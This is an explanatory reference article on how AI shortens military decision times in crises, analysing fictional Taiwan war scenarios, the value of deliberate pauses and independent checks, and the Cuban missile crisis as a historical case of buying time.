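# Buying time in military crises accelerated by AI

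## How AI shortens the time to decide in a crisis

Decision compression is the shrinking of the time between a warning and the moment a commander must act on it. Faster missiles and better communications shortened this time long before AI did. AI continues the trend by doing work that used to take people hours: finding a threat in sensor data, assembling the evidence around it and drawing up possible responses. The danger is that warnings are sometimes wrong, and people usually discover this by taking a second look, which they now have less time to do.

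Armed forces, governments and researchers have tried or proposed several ways to protect the time to decide. One is the deliberate pause, which means choosing to delay an action that could be taken now. Another is the human review point, where a process stops until a person has examined and approved the next step. Adversaries can also set up a crisis channel, such as a hotline, to talk to each other during an incident.

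### Deterrence, and how it fails by mistake

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, meaning that enough weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. The political scientist Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls a situation stable when neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. War can still happen, but only if someone deliberately chooses it.

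Here, a deterrence failure is an attack that the threat of retaliation should have prevented but that happens anyway because of error or misreading. Suppose country A's warning system reports missiles that do not exist, and A fires back at country B because it believes B has already attacked. A few more minutes to check a second sensor might have prevented this, but a more credible threat from B would not have, because A never doubted that B would retaliate against an attack.

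Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows more violent because one side's actions affect the other in ways nobody intended. Suppose country A moves its mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons so that country B cannot destroy them there. B's analysts see launchers heading for firing positions and put bombers on alert, which A then sees. Each side meant its own move to be defensive. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, describes an extreme version in which a machine selects a target and fires without human oversight, but considers fully autonomous lethal weapons a fairly remote possibility. The launcher exchange could happen without such weapons if each headquarters interpreted the other's moves quickly and wrongly. If automated systems drive the exchange faster than people can intervene, the result is called a flash war.

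### One warning, from sensor to order

A missile warning starts when a satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor or a radar detects the missile itself. Operators judge whether the signal is real. A commander hears their assessment, confers with others and presents options to the political leader, who decides. The order then goes out to the forces. In a nuclear alert, all of this has to happen within minutes.

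AI can speed up detection. American early-warning systems are already semi-automated, with human operators interpreting their output, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Software could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches. In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear-policy scholar at MIT, judges that the added risk of a false alarm is modest compared with the risk in the present semi-automated process. Horowitz is more worried, because developers have no large set of real nuclear attacks to train on and would have to simulate them. The two are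 partly discussing different tasks. Software can learn to recognise a launch because records of missile launches are plentiful, but judging whether the launch is an attack requires political and military context, which Agahi warns an AI system may lack.

Software then shortens the analyst's work by combining the data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, recalled that analysts once spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. His recollection appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The project grew into Maven Smart System, a platform built mainly by the software company Palantir. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East used it to combine 179 data sources on one map. This saves a lot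 of time, but an analyst looking at a merged picture can easily miss that two of its sources disagree, or that both go back to the same sensor.

AI can also save time by offering ready-made recommendations. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, the software marks a target it has found with a yellow box. The user selects the target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. For nuclear decisions, the president has so far had a simpler aid, a binder of reference material that officials call the Black Book. Long imagines it changing in steps, first to the same pages on a tablet, then to a tablet that works out what the president is trying to find, and then to one that recommends courses of action with their pros and cons. Long thinks any of these steps might be reasonable on its own, but that each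 probably adds risk.

Less time is available to save at the end of the chain, where software might route an order around damaged communication links.

AI would ease a crisis if the leader got all the time it saved staff. Horowitz and Messmer both argue that early-warning systems that recognise a launch faster could give the person who has to respond more time. Whether they do depends on what the adversary is doing meanwhile. In an invented example, a commander believes that a rival could strike in 60 minutes. Staff need 30 minutes to assemble the evidence and 15 to draft options, which leaves 15 for the decision. Software cuts the staff work to 5 minutes, which would leave 55. But the rival has bought similar software and could now strike in 15 minutes, so the commander has only 10 minutes to decide, 5 fewer than before either side modernised.

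AI can shorten the time to decide by creating pressure to act before a rival's system does, even if every machine works properly. Horowitz describes leaders who fear losing a conventional war so fast that they will have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. That fear could make less stable arrangements attractive, including launch on warning (firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an incoming strike, before it lands) and pre-delegation (giving local commanders advance authority to launch).

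Militaries have serious reasons to want faster decisions. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that the American staff system, designed two centuries ago, is too slow and too easy for China to disrupt, and that AI already cuts some decisions from days to minutes. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, who oversees the country's nuclear forces as head of US Strategic Command, has said the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly will have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", though he also wants to preserve human judgment. If two rival governments both believe in that advantage, neither will want to take longer to decide than the other.

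### Advice, approval and supervision

How much a person can do about an error depends partly on what happens if that person does nothing.

A decision-support system assesses a situation or recommends an action, and a person keeps the formal authority to decide. If the officer ignores the advice, nothing happens. Other systems prepare an action themselves but cannot use force until a person gives the order, which is one sense of having a "human in the loop". A supervised system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the shot goes ahead if the operator is distracted or ten seconds late.

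The differences are clear on paper but can blur under time pressure. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a commander could claim to be doing so with either four seconds or four hours to decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* raises the same doubt about nuclear decisions, where a short enough timeline could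 force people to rely on AI to keep up. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence, makes the problem worse.

### Three kinds of time

"More time" can mean different things in a crisis, and a measure that supplies one may leave the others as short as before.

An officer with time to check facts can consult another sensor, telephone a base or ask who last serviced the radar. The extra time helps little without an independent source, because studying the same combined data for another hour does not verify it.

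Time to deliberate matters even when the facts are certain. If a ship has been sunk, for example, the leader must still choose between sinking one in return, protesting and waiting. Horowitz draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between rapid, intuitive judgment (System 1) and slower, more deliberate reasoning (System 2). Haste pushes people towards System 1.

The time an adversary needs to answer is the easiest to forget because it passes in another headquarters, with its own sensors, analysts and leader. If state A issues an ultimatum at noon and strikes at one o'clock, but state B's government needs three hours to receive the message, debate it and reply, B has no chance to back down, however carefully A checked and deliberated.

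A human review point mainly gives the reviewer time to check. It may also give them some time to deliberate if the review takes longer than a glance. The adversary gains little from it and probably does not know it exists.

A crisis channel lets each government explain its actions to its adversary and ask what the other is doing, which can provide information that sensors cannot. It does not suspend military schedules, so aircraft can keep taking off while two leaders are on the telephone. But the slowness of conversation can be useful. At the roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists report, one panellist argued that delay in answering a possible nuclear escalation can itself calm the situation, because diplomacy and other human channels make governments move more slowly and with more constraint. The report calls this delay "decision latency", and its policy options include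 a rule against designs that automatically shorten deliberation in a crisis.

A deliberate pause can provide all three kinds of time, but it doesn't guarantee any of them, because the staff may spend the whole delay preparing the strike. An adversary who doesn't know about the pause may interpret the silence as preparation, so a pause often requires a channel for telling them about it. The commander must also still be able to act after the pause. A commander who expects to lose the missiles in ten minutes will not agree to a longer delay, which is why confidence in a second strike is so important for slowing a nuclear crisis.

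### What armed forces use in late 2026

The best-documented examples are American, and most concern targeting. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every US combatant command was using the AI system Maven by March 2026. These commands are the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as nuclear forces. NATO allies also use Maven. Officials told a conference that it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The war with Iran began between those dates, on February 28. One of the officials, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

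That is an average of roughly 340 targets a day. The figure does not show how long anyone spent on each, because it doesn't account for how many people shared the work. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools cut processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Even if both statements are true, it is unclear how much of the decision remained by the time it reached a human.

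CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of analytical rigour. Its most striking evidence is a series of army exercises in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. This is good evidence of efficiency but much weaker evidence about judgment, since a smaller team has fewer people who might object. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes modern militaries as trading deliberation for speed. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, which killed more than 150 people on the first day of the war, as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence.

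Newer tools take on more of the planning. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced software agents that scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department says the network does not select or strike targets autonomously, which makes it a decision-support system. Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, have suggested that similar tools could let the air force reconsider the 72 hours it has long allowed for planning a day's sorties. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans to improve warning by combining satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts might miss.

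Other countries' systems are harder to describe from public sources. Mysyshyn told Congress that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Messmer cites reports that Israel's Lavender system, which identifies targets, had a high error rate and that operators had too little time to verify its recommendations.

### What is not public about nuclear command

*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and conventional operations, although work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. But nuclear and non-nuclear uses overlap. Long points out that machine learning already helps to sort the satellite images on which much American targeting depends, including nuclear targeting. In 2022 the US government promised to keep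 a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" seems to include even the warning of an attack.

Because governments classify the details, outsiders do not know which AI models, if any, contribute to a live nuclear warning, how heavily operators would weigh their output, or whether options drafted by software would reach a leader in an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology's 2025 workshop on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, therefore used hypothetical scenarios written by its organisers, some of which include near-disasters caused by AI.

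The Soviet Union built a semi-automated command system called Perimeter, which by most accounts would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. Because the system was secret, experts still disagree about how it functioned and whether it was ever fully in service. Horowitz says the evidence on AI in nuclear forces is too thin for an empirical judgment, but predicts that the less a state trusts its second-strike capability, the more it will be tempted to automate. Horowitz's candidates are North Korea and perhaps Pakistan.

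## A fictional Taiwan war and how it could have ended differently

No two nuclear powers have yet fought a war with AI on both sides, so researchers have to use fictional scenarios to study one. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) describes a fictional war over Taiwan in 2030 that goes from a collision at sea to a recommendation to use nuclear weapons in 85 minutes. Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, also opens the 2023 book *AI and the Bomb* with a version of this story, according to a review for the Arms Control Association.

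In the 2024 version, Johnson thinks that the fear of nuclear war does not limit how far a small conflict can go. Johnson's reasons are that every small conflict carries some risk of getting out of control, and that governments add to the danger by using that risk to put pressure on each other. Many strategists infer such a limit from the stability–instability paradox. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this paradox in a 1965 essay, arguing that a stable nuclear balance can make smaller conflicts more likely because neither side expects them to end in nuclear war.

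### The war by the clock

In the story, the United States and China are intense rivals and have both put AI into their nuclear command networks. The United States has accepted "mutual vulnerability", meaning it could not escape Chinese retaliation by striking first. Washington rushes a prototype, the Strategic Prediction & Recommendation System (SPRS), into service before finishing its tests. Its designers intended it for non-lethal work such as logistics, cyber operations and energy management. Beijing doesn't want to fall behind and introduces a similar system, the Strategic & Intelligence Advisory System (SIAS). The day before the war, Taiwan's president receives a senior American delegation.

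| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese reconnaissance vessel in Taiwan's waters and sinks it. |
| 06:50 | Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations push events past a threshold for action that Beijing set in advance. |
| 07:15 | Cyber intrusions against US and Taiwanese military systems surge. China's automated military logistics start up, and its mobile nuclear launchers make suspicious movements. |
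| 07:20 | SPRS classes this activity as a serious threat and recommends a show of force. |
| 07:25 | The White House approves a flight by an autonomous strategic bomber over the Taiwan Strait. |
| 07:35 | SIAS reports more communication than usual between the US Indo-Pacific Command and the Pentagon. |
| 07:40 | SIAS raises the threat level for a pre-emptive American strike. |
| 07:45 | SIAS recommends a limited non-nuclear strike on important US targets in the Pacific, such as Guam. |
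| 07:50 | Chinese military leaders approve the strike. |
| 07:55 | SPRS warns Washington of the coming attack and recommends a limited nuclear response. |

Johnson does not say when Washington approved the nuclear response, only that a limited exchange killed millions of people before both sides agreed to stop. The dates also do not match, because the story opens with leaders authorising the exchange on 12 December but the collision happens on 14 June.

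In the story, people approve both the bomber flight and the Chinese strike, each within five minutes of the software recommending it. Investigators later find it reassuring that neither side used fully autonomous weapons. The term "flash war" echoes the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, and the story has a similar loop in which each side's software responds to what the other side has just done. SIAS raises the alarm at 07:35 on the evidence that American headquarters are communicating more, as they would in any crisis. After the war, the systems' designers cannot fully explain the recommendations.

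Johnson mentions another ending in a footnote but says there is no space to explore it. In that ending, American or Chinese commanders "buy time for more deliberation" and prevent the deterrence failure. A convincing version would have to show what the commanders did with the time.

### Rules for changing the story

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Historians have long distrusted counterfactuals because convenient ones are easy to invent. In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging them. A counterfactual should state its cause and effect clearly, link them by principles that are consistent with the cause, and change as few known facts as possible. It should also fit accepted theory and statistical evidence, and imply something researchers could look for in other cases. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different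 About a Counterfactual?*, kept several of these criteria and added rules about side effects. Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, adapted the criteria to imagined futures, where keeping to known facts means using only technology that exists or is already in development.

Lebow's example of a small change is Archduke Franz Ferdinand's motorcade keeping to its planned route in Sarajevo in 1914. A first attempt to assassinate him that day had failed, and the assassin got another chance only because the motorcade took a wrong turn and the archduke's car stopped nearby. Without the wrong turn, the archduke might well have survived. The change also has to arise from the situation. Giving Cleopatra an ugly nose so that Mark Antony never falls in love with her is a small change too, but there is no particular reason why she should have had one.

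The change must not undermine the rest of the argument. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, because people would have had a reason to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars would almost certainly have built railways too. For the same reason, an alternative to the flash war should not begin with a treaty that requires both governments to wait an hour before attacking. Governments that could agree to this would probably not have rushed untested systems into service, and the crisis might never have started.

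Every step from cause to outcome in a counterfactual needs to be stated, and each extra step makes the outcome less likely. Lebow imagines that Mozart lives to 65 and founds a new artistic style, which weakens romanticism, then nationalism, and so prevents both world wars. If each of five steps has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all five happening is about 3 per cent. This is why the scenarios in Johnson's 2022 article have few steps between cause and outcome.

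The writer also has to ask what would follow the changed event. With better weather, the Spanish Armada might have landed an army and conquered England in 1588, but the historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think England would soon have thrown off Spanish rule. Lebow uses the term "second-order counterfactuals" for later developments that can return history to its old course. In the Taiwan story, the question is whether a war avoided at 07:25 would still break out later in some other way.

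### What a pause could reveal

The alternative below is original to this reference. The story is unchanged until 07:20, when one official asks for a short delay before leaders approve the software's recommendations. The request is plausible because Washington knows that SPRS is an unfinished prototype and Beijing introduced SIAS in a hurry. Each approval is a branch point, where a different choice would change what happens next.

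When the White House has to decide about the bomber at 07:25, an adviser could ask for a half-hour delay. This would do little harm, because the flight is a signal to Beijing and does not defend anyone. Staff could telephone Taipei and confirm that the day began with a collision in which no Chinese sailor died. Analysts could re-examine the mobile launchers, whose suspicious movements occur around the time China's automated logistics start up. Software may have set the launchers moving without any commander ordering preparations for war. Human review is especially useful here because, as Messmer notes, peacetime data differ from crisis data. Software trained on data in which launchers move only during exercises could easily misclassify their movements now.

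Beijing would learn nothing from this delay unless Washington announced it, and an unannounced delay might make things worse. Officials checking facts would be making calls between Hawaii and the Pentagon, the kind of traffic that SIAS treats as a warning sign at 07:35. Washington would therefore need to tell Beijing at the start that it was investigating the collision and had not sent any bombers. Chinese radar could help confirm the claim about the bombers.

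At 07:50 the Chinese leaders have a harder choice, because they fear an American strike that would disarm them. If they are right and they wait fifteen minutes, they could lose the weapons they plan to use. But they have reasons to doubt that such a strike is coming. The United States has accepted that China could retaliate, and some of China's launchers are already on the move, which makes them harder to hit. Radar operators could count the approaching aircraft, and a lone bomber looks much more like a show of force than an attempt to disarm a nuclear power. The leaders could also ask their analysts what else might explain the increase in American communications.

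In the original story, nobody asks about the bomber. If Beijing used the pause to ask, American leaders would also learn that a flight they meant as a warning looked like the start of a war, and they could turn the aircraft round in view of Chinese radar.

After 07:55, a pause would probably come too late to stop the Chinese strike, but it could still keep the war from becoming nuclear. SPRS has warned of an attack that has not yet arrived. By waiting, Washington could find out whether the attack was real and whether the weapons that landed were nuclear. This might take a while, because the Chinese plan includes cyber-attacks and anti-satellite weapons that could damage the sensors and links the Americans need. But American submarines at sea could still retaliate later, so the president would not have to use nuclear weapons because of a forecast. Beijing would see that no nuclear response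 had come and could stop after its first salvo.

The pause at 07:25 is the most promising because both governments would give up almost nothing and still have working sensors and no casualties. At most, it would prevent a nuclear exchange that morning without ending the crisis. The deepfakes would still be circulating, SIAS would still be running, and another collision a week later could start the same sequence. Leaders who trusted a pause to save them might also take bigger risks. Johnson quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that better brakes would not make the game of Chicken safer because the drivers would go faster.

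Johnson's 2022 article includes a similar way out of one of its scenarios, in which Russian proxies flood social media with false reports about Chinese missile launchers. In a footnote, Johnson suggests that software might expose the reports as false before they do serious damage, or that one government might reassure the other through a back channel. Either would take time, and the back channel would have to exist before the crisis.

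A pause also requires a person who can order it. In another scenario in the 2024 article, Chinese drones taking part in an invasion of Taiwan receive a warning about an American carrier group. They are low on power and out of contact with headquarters, so they attack without human oversight. The carrier is out of action by the time the Pentagon approves bombing a base that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. Johnson considers a version in which a human has the final say over the drones, but expects the tactical advantages of autonomy to prevail.

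### The same choices as an event tree

An event tree is a diagram of the ways a situation could develop. This one starts with SPRS's recommendation at 07:20 and splits at each decision into approval and refusal. Every branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching its end.

The numbers here are invented. Johnson's 2022 article deliberately leaves out probabilities because they are too crude a measure of what might happen in world politics, but invented numbers can still show how much the outcome depends on the links between decisions. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly argues that AI's value in analysing nuclear crises lies in mapping pathways, because it cannot be relied on to predict the outcome.

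Suppose nuclear use requires three human approvals: one for the bomber flight, one for the Chinese strike and one for the American nuclear response. In the original story people follow the software's advice, so we can set the probability of each approval at 0.9. The chance of nuclear use is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Now suppose that a pause before each decision lowers the probability of approval to 0.6. The chance of nuclear use falls to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. Leaders still approve more often than they refuse after any one pause, but the three pauses together prevent about seven in ten of the nuclear wars that would otherwise occur.

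This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the others. If all three rest on the same faulty data, their outcomes may be linked. In a hundred mornings like this one, the false picture might convince everybody on 60 and nobody on the other 40. Each decision would still favour approval on 60 mornings, but they would be the same 60, so 60 of the hundred would end in nuclear use instead of 22. The second and third pauses would not reduce the risk.

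A real crisis would probably fall in between. If the decisions were fully correlated half the time and independent the other half, the chance would be about 0.41.

The error is easy to make because multiplying probabilities along the branches is correct, as long as each one takes account of what has already happened. The probability on the second branch should be the chance that Beijing approves its strike given that Washington has already approved the bomber. If the same false picture convinces both governments, that chance is 1.

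In the flash war, the same fakes can mislead rival governments even if they use separate software, and each side can treat the other's response as evidence. Johnson's 2022 article recommends asking whether the causes in a scenario are independent, and concludes that those in its own scenarios depended on and reinforced each other. McDermott (2026) similarly argues about deterrence more broadly that rapid innovation, psychological biases and the spread of personalist regimes can interact to make deterrence failure possible, even though any one of them alone might not.

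Adding more reviewers therefore does little good if they all rely on the same data, but an independent source can help much more. Suppose the first two approvals are still either both given or both refused, but the president hears from a source unaffected by the false data before the nuclear decision. If the president then approves with a probability of 0.6, regardless of the earlier decisions, the chance of nuclear use falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36.

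The tree should include other routes to war. Suppose that after any refusal there is still a 10 per cent chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use in some other way. With independent decisions, the probability of nuclear use then rises from 0.73 to 0.76 without pauses, and from 0.22 to 0.29 with them. The pauses still help a great deal, but less than in the simple tree.

### Starfire: when officers voice their doubts

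Johnson's *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026) contains another Taiwan scenario, in which people do question the AI. It is set in 2028, when an American carrier group has moved closer to Taiwan after Chinese military drills. Starfire, a decision-support system that uses generative AI, estimates an 82 per cent probability that Chinese missiles will strike Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. Colonel Ryan, an intelligence officer, suggests the Chinese activity could be a drill or a show of force. Another officer adds that the AI has been wrong before and that diplomatic back channels are still open. Admiral Lewis overrules them. "We don't have the luxury of doubt," Lewis says, and worries about having to explain the loss of Guam to Congress.

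American forces raise their alert level and disperse aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. Chinese commanders interpret this as preparation for an attack, and their own system puts the probability of an American strike within 48 hours at 91 per cent. When China mobilises its missile brigades in response, Starfire's estimate rises to 95 per cent. The scenario stops there, with war apparently close. A companion scenario about India and Pakistan follows much the same course.

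The officers in this story have far more time than the leaders in the flash war, since the predicted strike could be up to four days away. They also have doubts and a way to contact the other side, but no procedure requires the admiral to act on those doubts. Lewis could have asked Ryan what they would expect to see in a drill but not in preparations for a strike, and kept the aircraft where they were until someone had looked for it.

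The rise from 82 to 95 per cent also illustrates correlated evidence. China mobilised because American forces had gone on alert, which they had done because of Starfire. The system was therefore partly measuring the effects of its own warning, although the new figure looked like confirmation. Comparing several AI systems might not solve this problem, as Johnson warns that their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

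Johnson recommends resisting overconfidence in the machine through "cognitive forcing", a set of techniques from medicine and aviation that make people slow down. For example, doctors take a diagnostic timeout to check their reasoning, and pilots go through a checklist before take-off. If a headquarters had a similar routine, a colonel could get a pause without having to win an argument with an admiral.

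The result may also depend on who is in command. *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (Johnson, 2026) uses Tetlock's distinction between flexible "foxes", who think in probabilities, and "hedgehogs", who hold to a doctrine. The two types would differ in how they trusted, questioned or overrode the same machine advice. A single figure such as 0.6 is therefore misleading, because one admiral might approve almost every time and another only rarely.

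### Objections to scenario fiction

Johnson accepts the common criticism that no evidence could prove a fictional scenario wrong, but points out that the alternatives have problems too. Statistical models learn from past wars, and nuclear powers that both used AI have never fought a war. The scenarios are meant to illustrate and challenge assumptions, and readers can change an assumption and ask how the story would change.

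That is a good defence of fiction as a source of questions, but Johnson sometimes also uses it as evidence. The 2024 article says its scenarios support the view that small conflicts between nuclear powers risk getting out of control. Each scenario in the 2022 article ends with the claim that the escalation would have been unlikely without the new technology, which the article treats as support for its hypothesis. But Johnson made the technology necessary at each step, so the escalation in the story can't happen without it.

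The stories can also seem contrived. Johnson says that fiction about future wars rarely considers how the fighting would end, but the flash war has the same weakness, since the two governments agree to stop within a sentence of the nuclear exchange. Oddly, a system designed for logistics and energy management ends up recommending a nuclear strike. Johnson tries to keep the stories believable by requiring plausible technology and sound theory, but the individual weapons and programs are more convincing than the speed with which everyone obeys them.

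Another criticism is that the author chooses the outcome. Johnson acknowledges that many stories about a war between the United States and China reflect the prevailing view in Washington, and that American think tanks used the novel *Ghost Fleet* to argue for a faster military shift towards Asia. The reply is that the scenarios in the 2024 article don't promote a cause and take Chinese and Taiwanese politics into account. But an author with no agenda still decides which characters listen to whom. Johnson used language models, including ChatGPT, to help with Starfire, partly to see how they would portray a nuclear crisis. Critics say that such models tend to produce tidy stories of escalation, so using them may have contributed to the officers' defeat.

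A vivid story can also make its ending seem more likely than it is. Lebow describes an experiment in which people read invented accounts of what might happen to patients after therapy. They judged those outcomes more likely than did people who had not read the accounts, even after learning that the accounts were entirely hypothetical. This is a reason for caution about both the flash war and the alternative in which a pause prevents it. But the same effect can be useful. Lebow and Tetlock found that experts saw the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis as less inevitable after considering points where it might have gone differently.

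Finally, fiction can exaggerate the importance of technology. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on decisions about politics and war. Johnson largely agrees that war will remain a human activity. The flash war has hard-line politicians and generals on both sides who ignore diplomatic approaches, which makes it hard to tell what the AI contributed. A clearer test would tell the story twice, with the same hard-liners but with SPRS and SIAS in only one version.

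Johnson also suggests using scenarios like these to design wargames in which the players' choices help decide the ending. Several teams could receive SPRS's 07:20 recommendation without knowing how the original story ends. Some would have five minutes to respond and others thirty-five, and half the teams in each group could also consult an independent source.

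## The Cuban missile crisis, with and without an automated blockade

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile bases under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October. Between those dates, Kennedy repeatedly put off an attack that many of his advisers wanted. Horowitz later asked what would have changed if a machine had enforced the American blockade.

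### How Kennedy made time

Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days while he consulted a small group of advisers, later called ExComm. By the evening of 16 October they were considering five courses of action, according to notes listed by the State Department. Two days later Kennedy met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, without revealing what he knew, as his brother Robert Kennedy (1969) recorded in *Thirteen Days*. Secrecy kept all five options open, because neither the public nor Khrushchev could yet force Kennedy to act, but it also allowed six more days of construction.

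Kennedy's advisers at first wanted to bomb the missile bases. The Maritime Executive's *Defusing the Cuban Missile Crisis* attributes the delay in bombing mainly to the fact that nobody could guarantee destroying every site. More weapons were also on their way by sea, which made a naval blockade attractive. A blockade let Kennedy put off the irreversible step of bombing while keeping it as an option.

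A blockade did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba, however. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) finds that the feasibility of Soviet nuclear retaliation strongly predicted which policy leading ExComm members chose. If so, waiting gradually weakened the option of an air strike, which it was meant to preserve, because each missile the Soviets finished made a later strike more dangerous.

Kennedy announced "a strict quarantine on all offensive military equipment" on the evening of 22 October, as Colman (2018) recounts in *Towards 'world support' and 'the ultimate judgment of history'*. The quarantine took effect at 10 a.m. on 24 October, so Khrushchev had about a day and a half to send new orders to his ships. By then 22 Soviet ships were heading for Cuba, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. ExComm had picked two to board and believed that submarines were escorting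 them. The CIA knew that all 22 had received messages overnight, but not what the messages said.

The Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back before they met the US Navy. The popular story that the two sides faced each other "eyeball to eyeball" at sea until the Soviets blinked is therefore wrong. According to an intelligence note of 25 October, reproduced in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, only tankers were still on course. The Americans asked one of them, the *Bucharest*, about its cargo and let it through after the crew answered that it was petroleum. Kennedy avoided a fight over a harmless ship, but he also gave another argument to advisers who thought the blockade was failing. By 27 October they were pressing him again to bomb and invade, according to the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*.

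That day a missile brought down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed services, discussed retaliation, but President Kennedy held back. That evening, Robert Kennedy spoke as if Cubans had been shooting at the planes. Historians later established that Soviet officers had fired the missile without asking Moscow, so a quick reprisal would have punished Khrushchev for an order he never gave. Kennedy's restraint left other American pilots at risk, since they had to keep flying unarmed over Cuba because the government had no other quick way to follow the construction.

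The last delay lasted one night. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to his office that evening. Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, reported that Kennedy offered to end the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles were removed. When Dobrynin asked about the American missiles in Turkey, Kennedy said that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty, but needed four or five months and could say nothing in public. Robert Kennedy (1962), in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, wrote instead that there could be "no quid pro quo". His memorandum also mentioned the four or five months, but someone crossed out that sentence by hand.

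Dobrynin's version has held up better. American officials denied a deal until January 1989, when Kennedy's former speechwriter Theodore Sorensen admitted it at a conference in Moscow, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The private exchange allowed both leaders to compromise without a public retreat or a quarrel within NATO. But the Americans' secrecy also gave the public the impression that firmness alone had worked.

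Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that work on the bases was continuing, that Washington would have to make decisions within 12 or perhaps 24 hours, and that taking too long to find a way out was itself very risky.

### What happened on submarine B-59

While Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin were trying to settle the crisis, a Soviet submarine captain may have come close to firing a nuclear torpedo. Four Soviet diesel submarines had left for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. American ships and aircraft were hunting them near the blockade line. One of the submarines, B-59, ran down its batteries and had to surface on the night of 27 October.

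Vasily Arkhipov, who is often credited with preventing a launch, gave his only known public account in a 1997 talk, which the National Security Archive (2022) published in English. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and happened to be on B-59. He described climbing to the conning tower with the captain, Valentin Savitsky, into searchlights, gunfire and aircraft passing 20 or 30 metres overhead. Savitsky was blinded and could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said the captain could easily have ordered an emergency dive, after which nobody would have asked whether the plane was shooting at the submarine or around it. Within a couple of minutes, they realised that it was firing past them.

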